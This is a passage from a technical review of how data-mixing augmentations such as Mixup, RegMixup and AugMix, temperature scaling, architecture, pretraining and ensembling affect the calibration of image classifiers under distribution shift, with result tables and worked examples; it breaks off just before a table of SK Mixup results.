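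Temperature scaling worsened the Mixup ResNet-50's calibration on both sets of new photographs. Its temperature of 0.82, chosen to suit clean images, raised every confidence, and AdaECE on CIFAR-10.2 rose from 7.7% to 10.6%. Raising confidence improved the Wide ResNet's calibration on CIFAR-10.1, so that network must have been underconfident on many of those photographs.

After rescaling, AugMix kept most of its lead over the baseline on CIFAR-10-C but lost it on CIFAR-100-C, where its calibration error was 12.2% and the baseline's was 9.9%. AugMix was still more accurate on CIFAR-100-C, classifying 68% of the images correctly compared with the baseline's 53%. AugMix has no ResNet-50 results because Pinto and colleagues could not train those networks to a competitive accuracy. They give no calibration scores for CutMix and did not test PixMix.

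RegMixup beat the scaled baseline in all eight rows. It was also more accurate than both the baseline and Mixup on every set, so lower confidence alone does not explain its lead.

### Identical scores before and after scaling

A few AdaECE values in these results are identical to two decimals before and after temperature scaling. AugMix has 3.94% on ImageNet-V2. Mixup with the Wide ResNet has 7.93% on CIFAR-10-C, although a temperature of 0.73 changes confidences considerably. Mixup with the ResNet-50 has 7.47% on clean CIFAR-100, with a temperature of 1.21. Chance could produce one such match, but copying errors seem more likely.

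Pinto and colleagues also report ordinary ECE, which is close to the scaled AdaECE for most methods. It is 3.97% for AugMix on ImageNet-V2 and 7.54% for Mixup on CIFAR-10-C, so the scaled entries are probably right and the unscaled ones are probably copies. If so, AugMix's apparent 5.6-point lead on ImageNet-V2 before scaling is unreliable, but Mixup's lead on CIFAR-10-C after scaling still holds.

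The third case is harder to settle. Its ECE of 7.49% again matches the scaled entry, but a temperature chosen to minimise ECE on clean images should not leave an error that large when the baseline reaches 3%. Mixup's growing lead on CIFAR-100-C came from the same network, so that result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

### Whether Mixup makes a network harder to calibrate

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, make the stronger claim that Mixup usually leaves a network worse calibrated than ordinary training after temperature scaling is applied to both. They trained ResNets with 18, 50, 110 and 152 layers on four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), with α set to 0.1, 0.5 and 1. They tested on clean images only and averaged results over three runs.

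The table gives the mean ECE of the four networks in percent, before and after scaling.

| Dataset | Baseline | Mixup, α = 0.1 | Mixup, α = 0.5 | Mixup, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.5 → 0.8 | 2.4 → 1.0 | 9.5 → 1.2 | 13.8 → 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6 → 0.7 | 2.5 → 1.1 | 6.5 → 1.1 | 11.3 → 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.8 → 2.5 | 5.2 → 1.7 | 5.6 → 2.4 | 8.9 → 2.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 21.5 → 1.3 | 9.1 → 1.6 | 3.3 → 1.5 | 6.3 → 1.9 |

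Before scaling, Mixup had the lower ECE in 29 of the 48 combinations of dataset, network and mixing strength. After scaling, it had the lower ECE in seven, tied in two and had the higher ECE in 39. The clear exception is CIFAR-100 with α = 0.1, where Mixup had the lower ECE with all four networks even after scaling.

Wang and colleagues also chose the temperature on the test images, which gives the best result any single temperature could achieve. Mixup was still worse in 40 of the 48 cases, so an unlucky choice of temperature on the held-out images does not explain these results.

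The penalty is small, though. The methods differ by as much as 18 points before scaling, but by about half a point or less on average after it. The exception is CIFAR-100 at α = 0.1, where Mixup is better by 0.8 points. Some of the scaled scores are close to what a perfectly calibrated network could get by chance. The evidence for a harmful effect comes more from its consistency across networks than from its size.

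**Soft labels as the cause.** Wang and colleagues trained networks on four partial versions of Mixup. One only shrinks images and labels towards their averages by a fixed amount, as Carratino and Cissé described. The table gives the change in scaled ECE from the baseline, in percentage points, averaged over networks.

| Version | Labels | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
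| Shrinks images and labels, no random mixing | soft | +0.55 | +0.91 | +2.24 | +1.26 |
| Mixes labels only | soft | +0.55 | +0.78 | +1.56 | +1.14 |
| Mixes images of the same class | hard | −0.21 | −0.11 | −0.69 | +0.13 |
| Mixes images only | hard | −0.16 | −0.21 | −0.53 | +0.27 |

Both soft-label versions raised the error on every dataset, and both hard-label versions lowered it on three of the four. Thulasidasan and colleagues measured networks without temperature scaling, where lower confidence counts as a benefit. This explains why their results seem to contradict these, as they found that mixing images but not their labels lost Mixup's calibration benefit. When temperature scaling can lower confidence instead, soft labels lose that advantage and only their side effects remain.

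One possible side effect is that soft labels make easy and hard images look too much alike. A single temperature cannot restore a distinction that training has weakened. In this invented two-class example, half the images are easy and half are hard:

| Network | Confidence on easy images (99% correct) | Confidence on hard images (75% correct) | ECE | Best ECE with one temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
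| Ordinary | 100% | 90% | 8% | 0% |
| Soft labels | 85% | 75% | 7% | 7% |

The ordinary network's logit differences are twice as large as they should be on both the easy and the hard images, so T = 2 corrects them. The soft-label network is underconfident on the easy images but well calibrated on the hard ones, so no single temperature can calibrate it on both.

The hard-label versions were less accurate than full Mixup on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. To keep the accuracy without the soft labels, Wang and colleagues propose blending the same two images twice, with different weights λ_1 and λ_2. If f_1 and f_2 are the network's outputs for the two blends and outputs blend in the same proportions as images, the output for the first original image is

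[(1 − λ_2)f_1 − (1 − λ_1)f_2]/(λ_1 − λ_2).

Training then compares this recovered output with the image's hard label. The two weights must be well apart, because dividing by a small difference magnifies any error. The best version of the method, which also separates the outputs inside the network, had a lower average scaled ECE than the baseline on all four datasets and raised accuracy by 0.4 to 3.4 points. Wang and colleagues did not test it on shifted images either.

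On clean images, Pinto and colleagues' results are more favourable to Mixup than Wang and colleagues' are. After scaling, Mixup beat the baseline on ImageNet. On both CIFAR datasets, it beat the baseline with the Wide ResNet but lost with the ResNet-50. Pinto and colleagues used α = 0.1 or 0.3, and at α = 0.1 Wang and colleagues also found an advantage for Mixup on CIFAR-100, though not on CIFAR-10. Weak mixing may therefore do little harm to later scaling, but no study has compared the same mixing strengths on the same networks under shift.

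*Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) confirms that Mixup can give worse calibration than ordinary training after scaling, and notes that theories of Mixup's effect on calibration would need to account for scaling. The result can reverse when classes overlap, so that nearly identical images can have different labels. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) shows that a network that fits such labels perfectly gives nearly every prediction a confidence close to 1. Scaling then has to push all its predictions towards random guessing, whereas training with Mixup can still give good calibration. It is therefore necessary to compare Mixup with a scaled baseline, but scaling cannot always fully replace Mixup.

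### Why a temperature fitted on clean images is too low under shift

Even the fair comparison leaves large errors on shifted images, and the opening example shows why. Among predictions with the same logit difference d, the likelihood of the correct labels is highest when confidence equals accuracy. In a two-class problem, this gives a best temperature of

T = d/log(accuracy/(1 − accuracy)).

For the baseline in that example, the required temperature is 4/log 19 = 1.36 on clean images and 3/log 3 = 2.73 on shifted ones. The smaller logit difference under shift lowers the temperature, but the drop in accuracy raises it by more.

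Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, tested this dependence on accuracy with a ResNet-152 on ImageNet. They kept the test images fixed and varied the ratio of misclassified to correctly classified images in the fitting set. Calibration was good when the ratio was close to its original value of 0.27 and poor when it was very different. Shifted images usually have a higher ratio, so a temperature fitted on clean images calibrates them poorly.

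One remedy fits two temperatures, the first on ordinary held-out images and the second on a selection with ten misclassified images for every correctly classified one. For a new test set, it blends the two temperatures according to how far average confidence has fallen, which requires no new labels.

A temperature fitted on clean images can shift a Mixup network's confidence in the wrong direction, as well as by the wrong amount, when the data changes. The Mixup network in the opening example requires T = 0.68 on clean images and 1.37 on shifted ones. Fitting on clean images therefore raises its confidence on shifted images when it should fall, and the gap there grows from 7 to 15 points. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) found a related problem in chest X-ray networks that were underconfident on their original data and had fitted temperatures between 0.75 and 0.82. On X-rays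 from another collection, scaling raised confidence in wrong predictions in all four settings, while ECE improved in some and worsened in others. Mixup's temperature on CIFAR-10 is 0.73, so scaling could also raise confidence in its wrong predictions under shift.

Temperature scaling can also worsen calibration without Mixup. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (Tomani, Gruber and colleagues, 2020) tested temperatures fitted on clean images and on images with noise added at ten strengths. The table gives mean ECE in percent over test images distorted in other ways.

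| Network | Unscaled | Fitted on clean images | Fitted on noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 20.2 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 13.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 5.7 | 4.5 | 9.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7, ImageNet | 9.2 | 13.5 | 7.4 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 6.3 | 14.3 | 9.9 |

Fitting the scaling on clean images more than doubled MobileNetV2's error. Fitting it on noisy images helped the CIFAR-10 network most but made VGG19 worse than no scaling, so adding noise is not a safe default.

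Two papers from 2026 also found large calibration errors under shift after temperature scaling. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested networks on subtypes missing from the training data, such as an unfamiliar kind of animal within a known broad class. With a ResNet-50, temperature scaling cut ECE on the unseen subtypes by 18% to 57%, but ECE on one ImageNet-based set was still 17.8%, compared with 1.4% on familiar subtypes. For satellite images under heavy simulated cloud, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports an ECE of 40.0% before scaling and 40.3% after it. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* reports that adding temperature scaling to CAMixup improved calibration on clean images but not under shift.

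In *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026) measured the shortfall at each severity of CIFAR-100-C with a vision transformer. They also tested a temperature that depends on how each prediction's confidence ranks among those on clean held-out images. The temperature is T = a(1 − q) + b, where q is the share of held-out predictions with equal or lower confidence, so less confident predictions get a higher temperature. All fitting used clean images, and the table gives ECE in percent.

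| Severity | Unscaled | One temperature | Temperature by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7 | 13.9 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 22.6 | 19.9 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 33.0 | 29.3 | 9.9 |

A single temperature removed only about a tenth of the calibration error at each severity. It also left an ECE of 9.4% on clean images, compared with 2.3% for the rank-based version, so shift was not the only cause of the remaining error. This network's overconfidence evidently varied too much between predictions for one temperature to correct.

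A more flexible correction might repair some of the distortion that a single temperature leaves in a Mixup network, which could change the comparison between augmentations again. On clean CIFAR-100 images, Chakraborty and colleagues found that their correction also improved networks trained with label smoothing, but they did not report results for Mixup.

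## Comparing augmentation with architecture, pretraining and ensembling

A user who wants better calibration under shift can change the augmentation, choose another architecture, start from a network pretrained on more images, or average the predictions of several networks. These options are hard to compare because newer architectures usually come with newer training recipes, many of which already include Mixup and CutMix.

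### Architecture and size

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues released calibration measurements for 180 networks from 16 families. They concentrated on seven of the families:

| Family | Design | Main training data |
|---|---|---|
| MLP-Mixer | simple fully connected layers, no convolutions | large labelled collections |
| ViT | vision transformer | large labelled collections |
| BiT | ResNet | large labelled collections |
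| ResNeXt-WSL | variant of ResNet | social media images with hashtags |
| SimCLR | ResNet | images without labels |
| CLIP | ResNet or vision transformer | images with accompanying text |
| AlexNet | early convolutional network | ImageNet |

All of these models except CLIP were also trained on ImageNet's labels; CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. Minderer and colleagues measured ECE with 100 equal-count bins, before and after temperature scaling on clean images.

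On clean ImageNet images, MLP-Mixer, ViT and BiT were both accurate and well calibrated, so they did not continue the trend of more accurate networks being worse calibrated. Temperature scaling made the differences between families clearer. At the same accuracy, ViT was better calibrated than BiT, and BiT was better calibrated than SimCLR.

Network size could not explain these differences. In most families, larger networks made fewer mistakes but had slightly higher ECE. For example, Minderer and colleagues reported an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 1.0% for one ViT, and 11.8% and 1.7% for a larger one. Changing the size of a BiT network improved either accuracy or calibration but worsened the other, and no size matched ViT on both.

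The effect of size reversed under shift. As ImageNet-C corruption grew more severe, ECE rose more slowly in larger networks than in smaller ones from the same family. It also rose more slowly in ViT and MLP-Mixer than in the other families, before and after temperature scaling.

The families that were best calibrated on clean images were also best calibrated on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Calibration gains from augmentation carried over much less reliably, as the comparison of clean and corrupted ImageNet images showed. Accuracy is probably part of the reason, because the families differed widely in accuracy and, within each family, ECE rose with classification error across the test sets. For some families, this relationship fitted a power law well, ECE = a·(error rate)^k, with a and k differing between families.

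### Pretraining

Minderer and colleagues tested pretraining separately by comparing BiT networks pretrained on three datasets. The table gives ECE in percent on clean ImageNet images after temperature scaling. The larger network has 101 layers and is three times as wide.

| Pretraining images | 50-layer BiT | 101-layer BiT |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 1.85 | 2.72 |
| 12.8 million | 1.82 | 3.11 |
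| 300 million | 1.85 | 2.36 |

Using over 200 times as many images had no consistent effect on ECE. Longer pretraining made the networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. In the 101-layer network, it cut the error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%.

Minderer and colleagues ruled out model size and pretraining as explanations for the differences in calibration between model families, and so concluded that architecture is a major determinant. They suggested that avoiding convolutions might help, but did not test whether differences in augmentation between the families contributed.

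Pretraining mattered much more in a comparison on shifted images. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) tested public networks with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the full ImageNet collection of about 21,000 classes. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, and Swin is a transformer. The table gives AdaECE in percent without temperature scaling.

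| Network | ImageNet-21k pretraining | Clean | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, 50 layers | yes | 1.8 | 10.0 | 19.7 | 1.7 | 18.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | yes | 1.4 | 5.3 | 23.5 | 4.5 | 12.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | yes | 2.8 | 2.5 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 8.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | no | 3.4 | 8.1 | 22.5 | 6.3 | 22.8 |
| Swin-B | yes | 8.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 7.5 |
| Swin-B | no | 5.0 | 8.7 | 20.5 | 5.0 | 22.8 |

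Without the extra pretraining, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B were within about 2 points of each other on every shifted set, although one uses convolutions and the other attention. Pretraining lowered the error of both by 12 to 15 points on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. It barely changed Swin-B's error on ImageNet-V2 and worsened the model's calibration on clean images.

Much of the calibration gain from pretraining may come from higher accuracy. Pretraining raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy by 10.7 points on ImageNet-R and 16.8 on ImageNet-A, and calibration error fell by less than that on each set. On ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy rose by 10.4 points and calibration error fell by 13.9, so lower confidence probably contributed too.

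These results don't contradict the small effect in BiT, because Minderer and colleagues measured that effect on clean images after scaling. Pretraining could improve recognition of sketches and renditions without changing calibration on ordinary photographs.

The way test images are resized and cropped can also change the result. Pinto, Torr and Dokania first tested every network with the same resizing and cropping, then with the settings recommended for each one. Switching to the recommended settings lowered the 50-layer BiT's AdaECE from 42.9% to 19.7% on ImageNet-A and from 8.5% to 1.7% on ImageNet-V2, with no change to the weights. Both reductions were larger than Mixup's gains on those sets. Scores for two architectures are therefore hard to compare unless the testers report how they prepared the images.

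### Recipes that already include mixing

A transformer's advantage over an older ResNet may come partly from its augmentation. DeiT, a standard recipe for training vision transformers on ImageNet, includes Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing. *TransMix* (2021) treats CutMix as part of the default recipe and reports that CutMix raised the accuracy of a small DeiT network by 1.2 points, to 79.8%. *SMMix* (2022) also uses Mixup by default when training transformers. ConvNeXt's designers adopted a similar recipe, and Pinto, Torr and Dokania describe its training as very close to that of transformers.

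An invented example shows why this matters. The table gives ECE on shifted images.

| Architecture | Plain recipe | Recipe with mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 20% | 13% |
| Newer | 19% | 12% |

A comparison of published networks would often include only the older network with the plain recipe and the newer one with mixing. The difference would be 8 points, and readers might attribute it to the architecture, which contributes only 1 point here. If the values for the older network with mixing and the newer network with the plain recipe were swapped, the architecture would contribute 7 points, but the published comparison would look the same. Mixing can also hide an advantage of a network's architecture by making the network underconfident on clean images.

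Published calibration errors vary widely even for a single architecture, ConvNeXt-B. On clean ImageNet images, Hekler and colleagues measured an ECE of 9.4% at 86.2% accuracy, while Pinto, Torr and Dokania measured 2.9% at 85.5% accuracy. Both groups used a ConvNeXt-B from the same software library, pretrained on the full ImageNet collection. Binning cannot plausibly explain so large a gap, so the weights or the image preparation probably differed.

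Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, compared a ConvNeXt with a vision transformer of similar size. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and had 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet. The ConvNeXt was better calibrated on ImageNet, which is evidence against the view that networks without convolutions are generally better calibrated. Vishniakov and colleagues note that Minderer and colleagues had tested older convolutional designs.

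Vishniakov and colleagues also tested CLIP versions of both architectures. These were overconfident on ImageNet and ImageNet-R, while the networks trained on ImageNet's labels were slightly underconfident. On ImageNet-R, the CLIP networks had higher ECE despite being more accurate. Vishniakov and colleagues concluded that training data and objectives may matter more than architecture. Their comparison cannot show which aspect of training is responsible, because the CLIP networks differed in both data and objective and were not fine-tuned on ImageNet.

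Minderer and colleagues, by contrast, had found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy. They used weights released by OpenAI, whereas Vishniakov and colleagues used weights from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction. Reports of CLIP's calibration therefore need to state which weights were used.

Some studies do hold the training recipe nearly fixed. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu et al., 2023) evaluated 117,702 small convolutional networks, made by training about 39,000 designs on each of three datasets. All networks in the same group of designs trained for the same number of epochs. The study ranked the designs by their calibration on clean images. A design's rank on CIFAR-10 barely predicted its rank on CIFAR-100 and did not predict its rank on a reduced version of ImageNet. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, the ranks on CIFAR-10 and the reduced ImageNet were negatively correlated.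 Even with similar training, then, a design that is well calibrated on one dataset may not be on another.

*OpenMixup* (2022) varies the architecture and the mixing method under a common DeiT recipe. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy advantage of CutMix over Mixup, in percentage points, was:

| Training length | DeiT-S | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 epochs | 4.1 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 600 epochs | 3.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

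The choice of mixing method mattered most for DeiT-S and least for ConvNeXt-T, and longer training nearly removed the difference for Swin-T. *Configuring Data Augmentations to Reduce Variance Shift in Positional Embedding* (2024) found that CutMix improved a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet but that adding Mixup lowered it again. An effect measured on a ResNet may therefore not hold for a transformer. A study that measured calibration on shifted images in a design like OpenMixup's, with an unmixed baseline for each architecture, would separate the effect of mixing from that of architecture.

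### Foundation models on natural shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues (2025) made the broadest test of pretraining on natural shifts. They used eight tasks:

| Task | Classes | Change at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Animals (Living17) | 17 | subtypes missing from training |
| Broad object and animal groups (Entity30) | 30 | subtypes missing from training |
| Wildlife photographs | 182 | location and frequency of species |
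| Everyday objects (DomainNet) | 345 | drawings, paintings and clip art |
| Tissue slides | 2 | staining at other hospitals |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | scanners, patients and frequency of disease |
| Retinal photographs | 5 | equipment, patients and frequency of disease |
| Mammograms | 4 | scanner |

For each task, they trained six architectures from scratch, including two ResNets, a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt. They also fine-tuned four foundation models: CLIP, the related SigLIP, and two that learn from images without labels, DINOv2 and MAE. For the medical tasks, they added a fifth, BioMedCLIP. They trained each of the 84 combinations of task and network with five different losses, for a total of 420 models.

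The fine-tuned networks were better calibrated under shift, whichever correction Roschewitz and colleagues applied after training. The advantage was especially large in Brier score, which also rewards accuracy. Most results appear only as plots, which show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size.

Foundation models are often large, so Roschewitz and colleagues also tested the effect of size. Among networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. A vision transformer fine-tuned from DINOv2 was better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch, so pretraining rather than size explains the improvement. This same-size comparison is stronger evidence than one between different architectures, though the pretraining data may have included images resembling the shifted ones.

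Fine-tuning can also damage a foundation model's calibration. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* that CLIP's confidence can stop matching its accuracy after fine-tuning, particularly on classes missing from the fine-tuning data. Their correction compares the original and fine-tuned networks' logits on each image and uses the difference to rescale confidence without changing the predicted class. It improved calibration across 11 datasets and five fine-tuning methods, including in tests on new datasets and kinds of images. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem in prompt tuning, which adapts CLIP by learning a small set of extra inputs. It tests its correction on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The original CLIP's calibration score is therefore a poor guide to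 the calibration of a fine-tuned version.

### What label smoothing says about Mixup

Roschewitz and colleagues did not test Mixup, CutMix, AugMix, PixMix or any other mixing method. The closest of their five training losses used label smoothing, which replaces a hard label y with

(1 − λ)y + λ/K,

where K is the number of classes and λ was 0.05. Another loss added an entropy penalty, which rewards the network for spreading its probabilities over more classes.

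Combining the two gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks for networks trained from scratch and not corrected afterward. On Living17 and Entity30, it halved ECE compared with ordinary training. Neither one alone worked as consistently. The combination often worsened calibration on clean images. Once Roschewitz and colleagues applied a correction after training, no loss consistently beat the ordinary one.

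Minderer and colleagues had found the same pattern on ImageNet-C. They trained EfficientNet-B4 networks with different amounts of label smoothing. Before temperature scaling, a network trained with smoothing always had the lowest ECE, and the best amount of smoothing depended on the severity of the corruption. After temperature scaling on clean images, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. Results for ResNets were similar.

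Their explanation, like the one for Mixup on CIFAR-10, is that underconfidence on clean images partly cancels the overconfidence that shift causes. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only family in their study trained with label smoothing, was underconfident on clean images and became better calibrated as corruption increased. After temperature scaling, its ECE rose with severity, as every other family's did.

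The same explanation fits the underconfident ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA networks in the 2025 study by Hekler and colleagues. Their ECE was 2.2 to 3.7 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on clean images, while that of older networks was 1.6 to 5.1 points higher. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images from 9.4% to 1.6%, but it raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at corruption severity 4 and 3.4 points at severity 5. It had similarly worsened a Mixup network's calibration on new CIFAR-10 photographs. After temperature scaling, the newer networks still had lower ECE than the older ones under severe shift.

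These experiments suggest that the soft labels in Mixup and CutMix can improve calibration under shift, but that this gain can disappear after temperature scaling. In direct tests of Mixup on ImageNet, scaling the baseline likewise removed most of Mixup's lead.

Results for label smoothing are only a partial guide to Mixup, though. Label smoothing softens every label by the same amount and spreads the extra probability evenly across classes, while Mixup blends in a second image and assigns the extra probability to that image's class. Mixup can also improve accuracy on corrupted images, and scaling does not undo that gain. In a direct comparison on clean images by Thulasidasan and colleagues, models trained with Mixup were generally better calibrated than those trained with label smoothing or an entropy penalty. Label smoothing results are an even weaker guide to AugMix and PixMix, which keep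 the original labels.

### Unrelated images and ensembles

In the study by Roschewitz and colleagues, the most effective correction for single networks required no change to training. They fitted the temperature on clean held-out images plus about one photograph of a texture for every ten clean images. They labelled each texture photograph with equal probability for every class. The loss on these photographs falls as the network becomes less certain, so including them raises the fitted temperature.

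The baseline from the earlier two-class example shows the effect. Its winning logit leads by 4 on clean images, where it is 95% accurate, and by 3 on shifted images, where it is 75% accurate. Suppose it also leads by 3 on texture photographs. With one texture photograph for every ten clean images, the best temperature satisfies

4·[s(4/T) − 0.95] + 0.1·3·[s(3/T) − 0.5] = 0,

where s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns a logit difference into a probability.

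| Images used to fit T | T | Clean gap | Shifted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 1.36 | 0 | +15 |
| Clean and textures | 1.61 | −3 | +12 |

Roschewitz and colleagues found on several tasks that the texture photographs reduce overconfidence under shift but cause underconfidence on clean images. The photographs helped even on medical tasks, where they looked nothing like the test images. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more complex method designed for shift.

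Roschewitz and colleagues also found that ensembles of three randomly chosen networks were better calibrated under shift than single networks, regardless of the correction used. Scaling each network before averaging gave better calibration under shift than scaling the finished ensemble, but scaling the finished ensemble was better on clean images for most tasks.

A property of averages probably explains this. If network m gives class k the probability p_mk, then on every image

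max_k (mean_m p_mk) ≤ mean_m (max_k p_mk).

An ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members. Suppose one network gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and another gives "cat" 0.3 and "dog" 0.7. Their average confidence is 0.8, but the ensemble's is only 0.6. An ensemble is also usually at least as accurate as its average member, so averaging calibrated networks tends to produce an underconfident ensemble. Scaling the finished ensemble removes this underconfidence on clean images, but leaving it uncorrected offsets some of the overconfidence that shift causes.

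This would also explain why texture photographs often worsened the calibration of ensembles, since both lower confidence. Label smoothing with an entropy penalty also lowers confidence. Without later correction, ensembles trained that way were much better calibrated under shift on all eight tasks but worse calibrated on clean images in five of them. Mixup ensembles are similarly underconfident on clean CIFAR images.

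The best results overall came from fine-tuning foundation models, scaling each on clean images without textures, and then averaging them. Roschewitz and colleagues did not test whether mixed-image training would improve this combination.

### Effect sizes side by side

Few published results allow a numerical comparison between augmentation and the alternatives. The RegMixup paper and the study by Pinto, Torr and Dokania both report AdaECE without temperature scaling on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch. Both datasets cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so testers don't have to select a subset of the outputs. The table shows by how many percentage points each change lowered AdaECE compared with the same architecture without that change.

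| Change | Network | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | ResNet-50 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| RegMixup | ResNet-50 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet-21k pretraining | ConvNeXt-B | 3.5 | 13.9 |
| ImageNet-21k pretraining | ConvNeXt-L | 2.6 | 13.1 |
| ImageNet-21k pretraining | Swin-B | −0.1 | 15.3 |

On sketches, pretraining gained about three times as much as Mixup. On new photographs similar to ImageNet's, neither was clearly better. An ensemble of five ResNet-50 networks gained 1.6 points on the sketches and 3.6 on the photographs, somewhat less than Mixup.

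The comparison is rough because the architectures, training recipes and possibly the image preparation differed. ConvNeXt and Swin recipes normally include Mixup and CutMix, so the models that gained from pretraining were probably also trained with mixing. The same pretraining could have a different effect on a plainly trained ResNet-50.

Temperature scaling might also change the ranking, since it erased Mixup's lead on both sets. Pinto, Torr and Dokania report only unscaled scores for the pretrained networks. Scaling could reduce these networks' calibration lead on sketches, but not their accuracy gain of 10 to 13 points.

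This table cannot include CutMix and PixMix because their published ImageNet scores under shift are RMS calibration errors. For ImageNet-C, Ovadia and colleagues report ECE for ensembles, while the PixMix paper reports RMS calibration error for augmentations. The AugMix paper compares AugMix with ensembles on ImageNet-C only in a plot. To learn whether a PixMix network or a pretrained ConvNeXt is better calibrated, a tester would therefore have to score both on the same images, with the same bins and a separate temperature for each.

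## Choosing among later mixing methods and combinations

Mixup's soft labels can leave a network underconfident on easy images, and temperature scaling removes much of their advantage under shift. Several later methods change the mixing rule or the training penalty to avoid these problems. Unlike most of them, RegMixup has calibration scores under shift both before and after temperature scaling.

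### Ranking confidence instead of blending labels

A blended label can describe its image badly, for instance when the dog hides most of the cat in a blend labelled 0.7 "cat". Noh, Park and colleagues (2023), in *RankMixup*, therefore trained on hard labels and used the blends only to put the network's confidences in order. One version of their method adds the penalty

max(0, c_blend − c_original + m),

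where the two values of c are the confidences on a blend and on the original image, and m is a margin. The penalty pushes confidence on the blend below confidence on the original.

The program presumably compares logits, which have no upper limit, rather than the confidences in this formula. Two confidences differ by at most 1, so every margin of 1 or more would train the network the same way, yet clean ECE on CIFAR-10 was 1.0% with a margin of 2 and 13.1% with a margin of 5. Noh and colleagues plotted overconfidence and underconfidence separately and found that large margins caused underconfidence. Temperature scaling cut ECE at a margin of 5 from 13.1% to 0.5%, the lowest ECE after scaling among the five margins they tried.

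The other version ranks several blends at once:

penalty = 1 − [Σ_q c_q/log₂(q + 1)] / [Σ_q λ_q/log₂(q + 1)].

Here q = 1 is the original image, with λ_1 = 1, and the blends follow in order of their mixing share λ_q. Confidence is meant to fall as the mixing gets stronger. As printed, however, the formula never directly lowers confidence, because the penalty shrinks whenever any confidence rises, though by less for stronger blends. For example, with three blends at λ = 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, confidences equal to λ_q give a penalty of 0, but a confidence of 1 on all four images gives −0.20.

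The table gives ECE in percent for a ResNet-50 on clean images, before and after temperature scaling.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.8 → 1.0 | 13.6 → 2.9 | 3.2 → 3.2 |
| Mixup | 2.9 → 1.4 | 8.7 → 2.1 | 1.9 → 1.9 |
| RankMixup, margin | 1.0 → 0.8 | 3.5 → 2.4 | 1.7 → 1.7 |
| RankMixup, several blends | 2.6 → 0.6 | 3.5 → 1.5 | 1.5 → 1.5 |

On clean ImageNet, the version with several blends had an ECE of 3.9%, compared with 7.1% for Mixup and 9.1% for the baseline. Noh and colleagues did not measure calibration on corrupted images.

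### Mixing similar images more strongly

*Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* keeps blended labels but sets the mixing strength separately for each pair of images. The reasoning is that a blend of two very different images is likelier to resemble neither class, which makes its label less reliable. The method, Similarity Kernel (SK) Mixup, works as follows:

1. Measure the squared distance between the two images in the network's internal features, and divide it by the average for the batch to get d.
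2. Compute τ = exp(8(1 − d)), using the default settings.
3. Draw λ from Beta(τ, τ) and blend both images and labels as in Mixup.

Similar pairs get soft labels and dissimilar pairs get nearly hard ones. When d is 0.8, τ is about 5 and the larger label share averages 0.62, while when d is 1.2, τ is about 0.2 and the larger share averages 0.90.

The evidence for this reasoning is mixed. In one experiment, a ResNet-34 was trained on blends of only the nearer pairs or only the farther pairs in each batch. When equal shares of pairs were allowed, nearer pairs gave a lower clean ECE in all five comparisons on CIFAR-10, but in only two of five on CIFAR-100.

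The full method nevertheless did well on corrupted images. These results are percentages for a ResNet-101 without temperature scaling, averaged over four runs. "Double blending", Wang and colleagues' method, blends the same two images twice and recovers an output for each original.

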